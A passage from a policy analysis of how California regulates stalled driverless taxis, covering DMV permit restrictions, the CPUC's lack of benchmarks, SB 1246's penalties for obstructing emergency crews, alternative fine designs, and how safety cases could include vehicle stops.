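The most important change is that the California DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather instead of revoking its permit. These limits are easier to use than a shutdown, which would be hard to justify over a cluster of blocked buses and so was not a very credible threat.

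### Thirty seconds and two minutes

Two duties in the new rules do have numerical limits. Both implement AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, and apply in emergencies. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away.

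The California DMV says the second duty requires cars already inside the zone to leave and bars others from entering, but the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction. After industry comments, the DMV revised its definition to follow the statute, under which a manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet". A company could therefore meet the deadline by sending the instruction in 90 seconds, even if a stalled car still blocked a fire engine.

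The Grant Avenue fire during the blackout shows what the rule might achieve. San Francisco messaged Waymo four minutes before the first crew arrived, so a two-minute deadline would have expired before then. If Waymo's cars had been able to obey, the one that later blocked an additional unit might not have been there, but a faster instruction would have made no difference if that car was already stuck.

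California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the DMV as saying that violations, which include breaking a closure order, may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The department would decide case by case.

### A restriction in use

In November 2026, the DMV used its new power to bar driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A department spokesperson told KQED that these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

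Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended driverless freeway trips in other states as well, but its cars kept running on California's surface streets, and it continued freeway testing with staff behind the wheel.

Although the case concerned construction zones rather than stops, it shows that the DMV will restrict a service before anybody is hurt. Discretion was useful because Waymo drives millions of miles, so four cars might not have raised a rate per mile enough to trigger action, and waiting for more data would have left workers on closed roads at risk. It makes sense for a regulator to act firmly on a few blocked ambulances too, whatever limit it sets for ordinary stops.

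The disadvantage is that nobody outside the department knows what would lead the DMV to do the same over blocked streets. The freeway ban will end when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken "effective corrective actions". CBS News reported that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but gave no threshold for passing. Under SFCTA's framework, an operator, its investors and the city would know the threshold in advance.

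### The CPUC's refusal to set benchmarks

The CPUC had an earlier chance to limit growth in August 2023, when it allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. SFMTA applied for a rehearing, objecting that the permit set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and did not require Waymo to report how often its cars interfered with street traffic. The city also argued that the CPUC had used too informal a procedure, gathered too little evidence and unlawfully ignored hazards to public safety.

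The city lost its case over Waymo's authorization, which "has withstood legal challenge", according to the version of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) published as a proposal on 4 September. The CPUC's rules on stoppage events have since given the city part of what it wanted on reporting, but the CPUC has not changed its position on performance. According to SFCTA, the CPUC adopted broad goals, including passenger safety, but declined to set targets for meeting them. SFCTA is one side of the dispute, and the CPUC might reply that the DMV is responsible for deciding whether a car drives safely.

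Without a target, no rule links a company's record on stops to whether it can expand. Waymo applied in January 2026, weeks after the blackout, to serve more of California. The CPUC's staff approved the application by letter, effective 14 August (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). The approval let Waymo expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego (CBS News, *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*, 2026). The staff may have considered the blackout, but they had no published stop rate to compare it with.

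The September proposal covered exemptions from vehicle rules, the return of suspended permits, disclosure of operating areas, airports, and cars built without driver controls. None of these is a limit on crashes or stops. The CPUC adopted the decision 5–0 on 3 December 2026, according to *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), an article on Teslarati, a site for Tesla enthusiasts.

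SFCTA had asked the CPUC to phase in airport service according to performance. According to Teslarati, the adopted decision instead allows airport service in every driverless programme as long as the airport consents, and the company need only notify the CPUC by email. An airport can therefore refuse a company whose cars block its terminals, a power cities do not have over their streets.

The decision also affects how service resumes after a suspension. A DMV suspension automatically suspends the CPUC permit. Cities and their transport agencies generally wanted the CPUC itself to decide when service could resume, while Waymo wanted CPUC staff to decide. Under the final version, the DMV's approval can be enough unless there is a passenger-safety issue for the CPUC to consider. If the DMV suspended a company for blocking fire engines, it might therefore be the only agency to judge whether the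 problem was fixed.

### What operators object to

Operators have objected to the evidence that a stop limit would rely on. Waymo complained to the CPUC in September 2024 that only expert review can show whether a stopped car needed help. That complaint matters more if the count decides whether a company can enter downtown. Omicron could have moved up much sooner if a tenth of its recorded stops in stage 4 had been errors.

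The objection applies mainly to the CPUC's definition. SFCTA's traffic-based test can also lead to disputes, but an auditor can usually settle them from video. A regulator could let companies contest individual stops and could itself review a random sample of them. That would cost far less than having experts review every stop.

Companies also object to answering to two regulators. Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission that it did not need new disclosures about where and when their cars operate, because the DMV already reviews that information. Tesla also argued that the information contained trade secrets. The commission proposed to publish the basic facts anyway, including maps, hours and speeds, but not the underlying technical detail. The same compromise would suit stop rates, because a company could publish its miles and stops without revealing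 how its software works.

Los Angeles transport officials wanted companies to attest to another 30 days of driving before some expansions, such as onto freeways. Waymo replied that the requirement is meant to give new companies experience before they carry passengers, and that an established company already has it. The California Public Utilities Commission agreed with Waymo. Two months later the DMV took Waymo off the freeways. Another 30 days might not have exposed the trouble with construction zones, but the episode supports SFCTA's view that a good record on one kind of road is limited evidence about another.

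The driverless vehicle industry's trade association welcomed the DMV's April rules for giving companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy", California Insider reported. A published stop limit would make that path clearer, since a company could plan its hiring and expansion around a known number. But it could also delay a company over stops it considers harmless, which is probably why operators prefer the DMV's discretion.

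### Matching emergency staff to the fleet

Fleet caps limit how many cars can fail at once, but SFCTA's framework does not specify how many people an operator must have ready to deal with the failed cars. An emergency plan that works for a pilot may not work for a full service, as Waymo found with its checks at dark signals during the blackout.

Suppose that 5% of an operator's cars need a local incident technician at the same moment, and that each technician can clear two cars an hour. In a pilot fleet of 170 cars, ten technicians would clear the eight or nine affected cars in about half an hour. At the stage 5 cap of 3,400 cars, the same ten would have 170 to clear and would need eight and a half hours. Clearing them in two hours would take 43 technicians.

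A permit could require the operator to show, before each fleet expansion, that it has enough technicians and remote assistants to handle a failure of a given size. The city could help choose the failure scenario, because it knows which streets its fire engines use, and could run a drill to test the plan. The operator would have to pay technicians, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. It could employ fewer of them by training other staff or sharing technicians with a competitor.

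California will soon have a chance to write something like this into its rules. SB 1246, signed in 2026 and effective in July 2028, requires companies to provide local technicians and to tell cities where their cars are during widespread failures. The DMV will set the response times, according to Infobae. If it set a single deadline for every operator and applied it to the worst evenings as well as the average ones, it would indirectly require larger fleets to have more staff.

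## Fining operators for vehicles left in the way

Unlike a permit limit, which depends on an operator's whole record, a fine can put a cost on a single stopped car. In March 2026, Senator Dave Cortese proposed fining operators in California for any car that blocked a lane for more than 30 minutes, or more than 5 if the car was driveable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 1246, on 30 September, but the final version had no general time limit. From 1 July 2028, cities will be able to seek penalties when an operator fails to send a technician, or when its car obstructs emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

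### How the time limits disappeared

SB 1246 began in February as a bill about how many seconds of sensor data a car must save around a crash, according to LegiList's *SB 1246* (2026). Cortese rewrote it on 24 March. The new version, described in the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), covered cars blocking travel lanes, bus lanes, bike lanes, crosswalks, intersections and fire hydrants, among other places. An operator had to move a driveable car within 5 minutes of detecting the obstruction. If the car needed staff on the spot or a tow, the operator had 30 minutes.

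| Stage in 2026 | Limit on blocking a lane | Rule for technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten bill, 24 March | 5 minutes if driveable, 30 if not | Arrive within 10 minutes |
| Senate amendments, 14 May | Same | Leave immediately, and arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time |
| Assembly staff proposal, 22 June | None | Leave immediately, with DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Signed law, 30 September | None | Leave immediately, with DMV guidelines due by 1 July 2028 |

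The May change to the technician rule came from Cortese himself, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary for senators, *SB 1246* (2026), shows that the limits on blocking a lane were still in the bill on 18 May. The Senate passed the bill 27–9.

The limits were removed in the Assembly, where the Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), written for a hearing on 22 June, recommended deleting them. Staff argued that a maximum time for a technician to arrive would set companies up for failure, because traffic is unpredictable. They cited 194,547 police-reported crashes in California in 2023 and the 87 hours an average Los Angeles driver lost to congestion in a year. They also called a $1,000 citation after five minutes unrealistic in any urban area.

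These are good objections to a 10-minute deadline for technicians. They are weaker objections to the 5-minute limit, which applied only to cars that could move without a technician, because Los Angeles traffic doesn't delay a remote assistant. The word "driveable" did need a definition, since a working car may still not move until somebody gets into the driver's seat. Legislators could have fixed that by applying the 5-minute limit only to cars that the company could move remotely.

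Committee staff were more willing to set a deadline for emergencies. They proposed a $10,000 penalty for obstructing an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requested a technician, even though traffic can be at its worst during an emergency. By 1 July, when another Assembly committee considered the bill, it no longer included the general limits. The Assembly passed it 65–11 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day.

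### What the signed law penalizes

The signed text of *SB 1246* (2026), available on GovBuddy, requires a company to dispatch a local incident technician immediately when it learns that an incident has left its car unable to move, blocking traffic or in need of on-site help. The company must also send one when an emergency official or 911 centre asks. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of these dispatch duties.

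The law counts traffic and parking enforcement staff as emergency officials for this purpose, so a parking officer who finds a robotaxi blocking a bus can demand a technician.

If a shared fault disables a substantial number of cars, the company must immediately tell the city where they are. It must also send technicians, "where appropriate", to those it cannot recover remotely.

The larger penalty is up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The March version set the same $10,000 penalty for any such interference, however short, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). That version also made three violations grounds for suspending an operator's permit or reducing its fleet. The signed law drops that provision, although the DMV can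 still use its own powers over permits.

City attorneys can sue over violations within city limits, and county counsel can sue over those in unincorporated areas. The court awards any penalty to the city or county that brought the case, so bus riders and patients receive nothing. It must consider:

- the nature, severity, length and consequences of the violation
- any interference with emergency response, traffic or public safety
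- whether the violation was isolated or repeated
- any other mitigating or aggravating circumstances.

The court may also consider causes beyond the company's reasonable control. After a blackout like the one in December 2025, a company could cite the power failure, and the city could reply that the company had chosen to program its cars to request help at dark traffic signals.

The $5,000 penalty is for failing to send a technician, not for a slow arrival, so a company that immediately sends someone from two hours away may have complied. The DMV's guidelines should discourage this, since the department must consider the location, type of incident, road and fleet size when it sets reasonable arrival times. But the law doesn't let a city seek a penalty just because a company missed one of those times.

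The city penalties also don't cover slow remote help. The law requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car. A company must certify that it complies before the DMV renews or expands its permit. If a dispatcher spends 53 minutes on hold, as one reportedly did during the blackout, the DMV could act, but the wait alone would not expose the company to a fine under SB 1246.

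Companies must also give the DMV their records of response times, immobilizations and obstructions every quarter. The DMV will publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. The law does not specify which statistics, so the DMV could publish the longest waits as well as the averages.

### Stops of 29, 31 and 300 minutes

Suppose a driverless taxi blocks a lane and its operator sends a technician as soon as it learns of the stop. If an official requests a technician, the request comes at the start.

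| Length of stop | Ordinary traffic, with or without a request | Emergency operation, no request | Emergency operation, with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 31 minutes | $0 | $0 | Up to $10,000 |
| 300 minutes | $0 | $0 | Up to $10,000 |

In any of the nine cases, a court could fine the operator up to $5,000 if it knew about the stop and sent nobody. Otherwise the law sets no fine for blocking ordinary traffic, even for five hours. Under the March version, a driveable car would have cost its operator $1,000 for the 29-minute stop and at least $5,000 for either of the two longer stops. On the example street used earlier to price delay, the 29-minute stop would cost other drivers about $2,300 in lost time.

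Minutes count toward the penalty only after someone requests a technician. If a car obstructs firefighters for 300 minutes but nobody requests a technician until minute 275, only 25 minutes count and the $10,000 penalty does not apply. This gives officials a reason to ask early, but under the law they are to ask when remote staff cannot reasonably deal with the problem, so a crew may spend the first few minutes talking to the company through the car's speaker.

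Most of the emergency obstructions described so far were too short to incur the penalty. The longer of the two blockages of San Francisco's Engine 2 lasted a little over eight minutes, and the one in Austin was probably shorter. The operator would owe nothing for either under this provision, whatever happened to the patient.

One of the senator's own examples is a borderline case for the penalty. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senator Dave Cortese's office says that a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025, and that a Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. Whether the penalty would have applied depends on when, or if, anyone asked for a technician. It would be more likely to apply to waits like the 90 minutes that San Francisco says some of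 its crews have faced.

The law does not define "law enforcement operations". A city could argue that the term covers an officer directing traffic around a stalled robotaxi. That reading would extend the $10,000 penalty to some ordinary blockages, and a company would surely contest it.

### Taking an operator to court

Cortese and the bill's sponsor, the union SEIU California, originally wanted cities to enforce the penalties much as they enforce traffic violations. Senate Judiciary Committee staff warned that the bill's wording probably would not allow this. The Assembly's judiciary committee then asked for amendments giving enforcement to city attorneys and county counsel.

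Going to court makes small penalties expensive to collect. If a city's lawyers spend 40 hours on a case at $200 an hour, the city spends $8,000 to win at most $5,000 for one missed dispatch. It would make more sense to sue over a pattern of violations or a single evening with many violations. If 20 cars each obstructed emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after a request, the maximum penalty would be $200,000.

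The city would know when its official made the request, but the company's records would show when it dispatched the technician. The DMV's published summaries may not help with an individual case, so a city might have to get those records from the DMV or through the lawsuit.

Prosecutors already had some power over robotaxi companies. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance noted in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that a passenger carrier that violates state carrier law or a CPUC order commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both. City attorneys can bring some of these cases. But prosecutors can act only if a company breaks a rule, and the CPUC has set no limit on how long or how often a car may block a street.

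### Three ways to charge for a stop

The $10,000 penalty is close to a fixed fine for any stop that exceeds a time limit. A city could instead charge for each minute or bill the operator for the public staff who dealt with the car. The table assumes a fixed fine of $10,000 after 30 minutes, a charge of $28 a minute, and one traffic officer who costs the city $120 an hour and stays for the whole stop. The $28 is the average cost per minute of a 10-minute stop on the example street, and the officer's rate is invented.

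| Length of stop | Fixed fine after 30 minutes | Charge per minute | Recovery of public costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | $0 | $812 | $58 |
| 31 minutes | $10,000 | $868 | $62 |
| 300 minutes | $10,000 | $8,400 | $600 |

The fixed fine is the easiest to prove, because the city only has to show that the stop lasted more than 30 minutes. But it gives the operator a bad incentive when choosing which car to rescue first. Suppose one car has been stuck for 20 minutes and another for 45, and only one technician is available. Reaching the first car in time avoids a $10,000 fine, while reaching the second saves no money, so the second car may wait much longer. Under SB 1246 a judge can reduce this problem by setting a smaller fine for a 31-minute stop than for a 300-minute one, but cannot go above $10,000 for either.

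A charge per minute gives the operator a reason to shorten every stop. If the rate rises during the stop, the operator also has a reason to clear the car that has been stuck longest first. But the city needs reliable start and end times for every stop, and an operator with thousands of stops has a strong incentive to dispute them. Billing automatically from the car's logs, with random checks against video, would keep the cost of running the scheme down.

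A charge that recovers public costs is the easiest to defend, since the city asks only for what it spent. But it is far too low to reflect the harm. The operator pays nothing if no officer comes, and pays no more if the car holds up a full bus.

Supporters presented SB 1246 partly as a way to stop cities paying for companies' failures. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) wrote for the League of California Cities that the bill would keep taxpayers from bearing the cost of moving stalled vehicles. Theresa Rutherford, president of SEIU 1021, made a similar argument in a release from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Requiring companies to send technicians should save public workers some time. But the signed law does not require companies to reimburse cities, so a city still pays for the time its firefighters spend moving a car before the technician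 arrives.

A city could combine these charges if state law allowed it. A per-minute charge suits ordinary traffic. The city could also charge for its own staff costs without double counting, because the drivers' lost time is a separate loss. Blocking an emergency crew deserves a penalty that starts well before 30 minutes.

### The argument over fixed deadlines

The free-market Reason Foundation criticized the bill's March version in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), which was based on a comment sent to Cortese in April. It argued that the bill would disrupt two years of work on the DMV's new rules implementing AB 1777, which were then almost finished. It also objected to "inflexible mandates with arbitrary criteria" where the state could have set performance standards.

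The foundation criticized the requirement for at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars, saying the ratio did not reflect how often cars request help. It also said the 10-minute deadline for technicians did not account for geography or traffic. Industry opponents made the same point to the Senate Judiciary Committee, noting that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes and that a technician might need more than an hour to reach a car on a remote highway.

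The foundation's case against the staffing ratio is convincing. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for roughly 3,000 cars. How quickly they answer is a better measure of whether that is enough. Legislators first relaxed the ratio to one worker for every five cars, then removed it.

The same reasoning supports the original limits on blocking a lane, which the foundation's comment did not discuss. A rule that a car must be out of the way within a set time is a performance standard, because the company can choose among better software, more assistants and more technicians to meet it. The signed law instead requires companies to dispatch a technician, which is one way to clear the street, and sets no deadline for clearing it.

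Supporters answered the argument for waiting by pointing to problems that had already occurred. SEIU California said the blackout had shown that the existing rules were inadequate for the number of cars already on the road. The California Professional Firefighters told senators that San Francisco's fire department had reported more than 70 cases of interference in 2023, and that firefighters should not have to leave life-saving work to move a car. These are strong reasons to require a fast response, but they do not show that a 10-minute response is possible everywhere in California.

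The Senate's May compromise set a target for technicians to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, which allowed for bad traffic and remote roads. Its weakness was that it put no limit on how long the slowest 10% could take. Waymo's count for the blackout implies that people retrieved at most 64 cars. A company with 1,000 technician calls a year could have left that many cars waiting for hours on one evening and still met the target.

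In the spring, *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, promised crews "a guaranteed on-site contact within 10 minutes". The signed law keeps the contact but lets the DMV set the time. The department could answer the objection about geography by setting a short target for dense cities and a longer one for rural highways. It could also set a maximum wait for the worst cases. Because these will be guidelines, their effect will depend largely on whether the DMV treats repeated failures as a reason to restrict a permit.

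### Comparable fines elsewhere

SB 1246 seems to have few close equivalents in the United States. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) calls it "one of the first state laws" aimed specifically at driverless cars that interfere with emergency response. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wrote to the Assembly Committee on Transportation that the issues the bill addressed had no equivalent elsewhere in the country.

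The association was arguing against the bill, and neither source surveyed city ordinances, so another state or city may have a similar fine. Cities in states such as Texas, which gives them little power over driverless vehicles, might not be able to copy California's fine. London's lane rental scheme resembles a per-minute charge but applies to roadworks, not stalled cars.

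## Including stops in a safety case

An operator pays a fine after its car has blocked somebody, but a safety case requires the operator to explain beforehand why its cars should rarely block anyone, and then to keep checking whether the explanation holds. Developers mostly write safety cases about crashes, but the same method works for stops.

### From claim to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers start with a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in San Francisco", and break it into narrower claims until they can support each one with a test result, a calculation or a record. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe three ways the argument can fail. The evidence may be weak, the narrower claims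 may leave out part of the broad one, or an assumption from the design stage may stop being true on the road.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. The current edition, from the standards organisation UL (2023), is 291 pages long and mostly lists topics for a company to consider rather than tests to pass. Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that companies "only have to do the stuff that matters" for their own vehicle.

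The standard also requires companies to keep testing their argument after launch, using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company must find the gap in its argument. A count of stops with no threshold may help engineers, but it isn't a safety performance indicator.

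An indicator that stays within its limit is weaker evidence for a claim than a breach of the limit is against it. As Ratiu and colleagues point out, the claim can be false even when the indicator is within the limit, for example when a car blocks an ambulance too briefly for the stop to count.

### A short case for stops

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case. A matching claim for stops would be that the vehicle's unplanned stops do not impose unreasonable risk on its passengers or other people. The table breaks this claim into four sub-claims for an invented fleet that drives 1 million miles a month. The limit on stops over 15 minutes is the strictest in SFCTA's permitting framework, and the other thresholds are invented.

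| Sub-claim | Evidence before launch | Indicator and threshold | What happens if the fleet crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place.** Cars rarely stop where a stop is dangerous, such as on rail tracks or outside a fire station. | Simulated faults near every such place on the map | Stops there, of any length: no more than 1 per million miles | The company routes cars away from the place the same day, until it has fixed the cause |
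| **Duration.** A car that blocks a lane soon moves. | Timed trials of remote help and technicians | Stops over 15 minutes: no more than 13 per million miles | The company adds no cars, and cuts the fleet if the next month is no better |
| **Access.** Emergency crews can quickly get a car out of their way. | Drills with the fire department, including some without a phone signal | Time from first contact until the way is clear: never over 3 minutes | The company withdraws from that fire station's district until crews can repeat the drill successfully |
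| **Passengers.** Riders can get out safely or get another ride. | Trials of the doors, support line and replacement cars | Riders who wait over 15 minutes for help: no more than 1 per 100,000 trips | The company limits service to areas and hours in which staff can reach riders in time |

Writing down the response in advance matters because a company that has just missed a target has a strong incentive to explain the miss away. Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses, including lowering speeds, closing areas to the vehicles, updating software and grounding the whole fleet. The company must also correct the safety case, since a missed target means part of its argument was wrong.

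Some alarms will be false. A fleet that stops in a dangerous place once every 2 million miles on average would have two or more such stops in about 9% of months, so it would cross the Place threshold roughly once a year by chance. Koopman and Kane therefore advise checking the fleet's history before deciding that a rare event has disproved a claim. For stops on rail tracks, however, a false alarm leads only to a detour, so the company can reroute first and study the history afterwards.

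The Access threshold works differently, because a single case over three minutes crosses it. That seems right for emergencies, but the company would need the fire department's reports as well as its own logs to find every case.

All four indicators record trouble that has already happened. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a safety case that relies only on such "lagging" indicators does not meet UL 4600. Companies also need "leading" ones, which give warning before a serious loss. For stops, one candidate is the number of cars waiting for a remote assistant.

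### When the stops arrive together

The Duration sub-claim assumes that remote staff will be free when a car needs them, but the table leaves this assumption out. Suppose a team can clear 20 stops an hour, or one every three minutes on average, and receives five requests in a normal hour. If the requests arrive independently, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average of 1/(20 − 5) hours, or four minutes, between a request and the car moving.

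The team seems to have four times the capacity it needs. If requests are independent and average five an hour, more than 20 would arrive in one hour only about once in 1,400 years of round-the-clock service. A reviewer who accepted the independence assumption could reasonably conclude that the company was overstaffed.

Then a power cut stops 500 cars at once. The team clears the last of them after 25 hours, and the average car waits 12.5 hours. Ordinary requests keep arriving at five an hour, so the team needs about 33 hours to clear the whole backlog. The power might return sooner, or staff might go out and drive the cars away, but the remote team could not clear most of the cars that evening.

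Waymo's remote assistants fell behind in much the same way during the December 2025 blackout. The service depended on the assumption, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Waymo had written it down, because the company has published its approach to safety cases but not the case itself.

The danger was foreseeable. In 2023, UL described a scene with a burning building, a crowd in the road and traffic signals without power as an example of what a safety case must consider. That August, a line of Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the phone network. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or power to traffic signals.

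Even a company that argues carefully can miss the problem if it considers one car at a time. In another of UL's examples, a company doesn't run its service in snow but plans for an unexpected snowfall. Its cars can stop safely in their lanes, and the company argues that snow is rare enough there that the added risk is acceptable. That may be true for each car, but when it does snow, all the company's cars in the city may stop within the same hour, and the snow will also slow the people sent to fetch them.

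Adding a sub-claim about shared causes would fix this problem. For example, the sub-claim could be that no single fault or outage leaves more cars needing help than staff can free within 30 minutes. One team can free ten cars in that time. The company could meet the target by hiring more staff or by reducing the number of cars that need help.

| Cars that still need help in the outage | Time for one team to free them all | Teams needed to finish in 30 minutes |
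|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 hours | 50 |
| 50 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 5 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1 |

No company will keep 50 teams waiting for a blackout, so most of the improvement has to come from the cars. They could cross dark signals without requesting confirmation, as Waymo's cars in a blacked-out district now do more often, or park out of the way. But a car that requests confirmation less often may make more mistakes in the intersection, so a company that changes this setting must revisit its arguments about both crashes and stops.

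When an outage spreads gradually, the number of waiting requests would give the team some warning, while the monthly indicators would come far too late. Five waiting requests are 15 minutes' work for this team. If requests rose to 100 an hour, the queue would reach five in under four minutes. At that point the company could stop accepting trips, send moving cars to park and call in technicians.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose a check on the indicators. If serious losses occur while all the indicators lower in the tree stay within their limits, the company has been measuring the wrong things. An outage that blocked fire engines while crash rates and routine response times looked normal would be an example.

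### What the standard, Waymo and the DMV cover

UL 4600 covers obstruction in part. It requires a company to justify the risk of stopping in a lane, and to argue that excluding any awkward condition is safe. But Koopman and Widen summarise its definition of a loss as covering damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of people or animals. That includes a patient who dies because an ambulance arrives late, but does not clearly include forty-five bus riders who get home late or a passenger stranded unhurt.

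The standard also gives limited guidance on remote staff. It requires a company to identify how people contribute to the vehicle's safety, but doesn't detail how to make sure they perform well enough. It also leaves society to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 closely and still have to choose its own limit for blocked ambulances and its own number of remote assistants.

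Waymo's release criteria deal with stops more directly. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company uses before it releases new software or expands its service. One, called "Impeded Progress", compares the predicted rate of improper stops, strandings and slowings with targets for four things:

- stops near high-speed routes
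- delays to other vehicles
- cars that cannot finish a trip, or accept another, and need recovery away from a depot
- the estimated contribution to crashes.

This criterion is wider than a crash rate, and Waymo adopted it voluntarily. It covers obstruction and the retrieval of stranded cars, but "stranding" refers to the vehicle, so a rider who waits 40 minutes before the car drives on may not count as stranded. The criterion does not mention emergency access. An ambulance is one of the "other vehicles", but a target based on average delay would give its delay no more weight than a delivery van's.

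The criterion assesses the car's behaviour. Waymo analyses remote assistance separately, as part of operations, and reviews operational readiness alongside the twelve criteria. A service could pass each review separately even if the cars' combined requests would overwhelm the staff. Waymo considers the planned size of the service when it sets its targets, which should help, but the blackout came seven months after the company published the criteria.

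The paper gives no targets, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the company missed its target that evening or had accepted such an event as rare enough. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company compares its predictions with what happens on the road. Outsiders can make a similar comparison for crashes, because Waymo publishes data on them, but not for the length of its stops.

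California's 2026 rules require a "comprehensive description" of a safety case. The California DMV said it does not prescribe a standard because several recognised approaches exist and none covers everything. A company must state which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports the argument. It does not have to submit all the evidence, which the department said could be highly technical and voluminous.

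The department also dropped the word "completed" from its definition, because companies should keep revising a safety case for as long as they use the system. That is sensible, and an outage like the one in December 2025 should prompt a revision. But the freedom to choose a standard matters a great deal for stops, because the standards differ on whether a blocked street is a safety problem.

### A safety matter or a service matter

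The argument for treating blocked traffic as a service problem rather than a safety problem starts from the car industry's definitions. ISO 26262, a widely used standard for vehicle electronics, defines harm as injury to people and covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A robotaxi that stops because it is uncertain may have hurt nobody and may be working as designed. On this view, a bus delayed by the stop is in the same category as ride comfort and fuel economy, which UL 4600 leaves out. The industry's trade association argued similarly in 2023 that data on stops had no bearing on safety.

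Another reason to keep the category narrow is that engineers who must reduce every kind of inconvenience in the name of safety may pay less attention to the failures that kill people.

Koopman and Widen reply that such a car is safe only in a narrow sense, because it avoids its own crash by creating a problem for everyone around it. They call robotaxis that block emergency vehicles after a safety shutdown "a poster child" for the problem. They define loss to include "negative societal externalities", and risk to include patterns of losses as well as single events. Many cars failing together therefore counts as more than a series of small delays.

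Koopman and Widen's larger objection is to treating safety as a single net total. If driverless cars halved road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, many people would reasonably refuse to call them acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen would require a company to meet a set of separate limits, which they call safety constraints, and would not let a good result on one make up for a failure on another. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) compares the usual definition of safety to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want food that is edible.

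Constraints are also easier to engineer than a complete analysis of city traffic. A designer cannot predict every way a stopped car might affect a fire response, but can write a rule that cars leave the travel lane when a fire truck with its lights on is nearby. Another suggestion is that cars avoid a street where a robotaxi is already stuck, which would have limited the clusters of stuck cars during the blackout.

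Koopman and Widen's definition is weak because it is so broad. They also list robotaxis drawing passengers away from safer public transport as a safety problem. That could lead to deaths, but an engineer writing a safety case can do little about it. Koopman and Widen accept that some losses may deserve very low severity, but someone still has to decide which ones.

Emergency access is a safety matter under either view of harm. A delay in reaching a patient in cardiac arrest can be fatal, whether or not the car malfunctioned. NHTSA took the same position in July 2026 when it threatened enforcement over interference with first responders. Stops on rail tracks and stops that force drivers to swerve are safety matters too, because they can cause crashes.

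Ordinary delay is closer to a service matter, and a price or permit limit can deal with most of it. But that doesn't justify leaving long stops out of the safety case. A car that has blocked only a bus for ten minutes may block an ambulance in the eleventh, and neither the car nor its remote assistant can predict when that will happen. Waymo includes delays to other vehicles in its safety criteria, which suggests that it accepts some of this reasoning.

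### What a rate cannot show

A stop rate reflects the conditions in which the cars have driven. If a fleet covers 5 million miles without a power cut, its stop rate provides almost no evidence about what would happen in one. A safety case can require the company to explain what would happen before anyone is harmed, and to support the explanation with a simulation or a drill.

A safety case can also consider stops and crashes together, rather than as separate rates. If a company made its cars more willing to proceed through intersections where the traffic signals are out, its stop rate would fall immediately, but any extra crashes might take millions of miles to appear. Reviewers could ask for evidence on both before the company releases the change.

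Outsiders can calculate a rate and use it to compare companies. A well-written argument is harder to check and may persuade people even if it is false. A rate works best inside the safety case, as an indicator that can show the argument is wrong.

### When the operator writes the case

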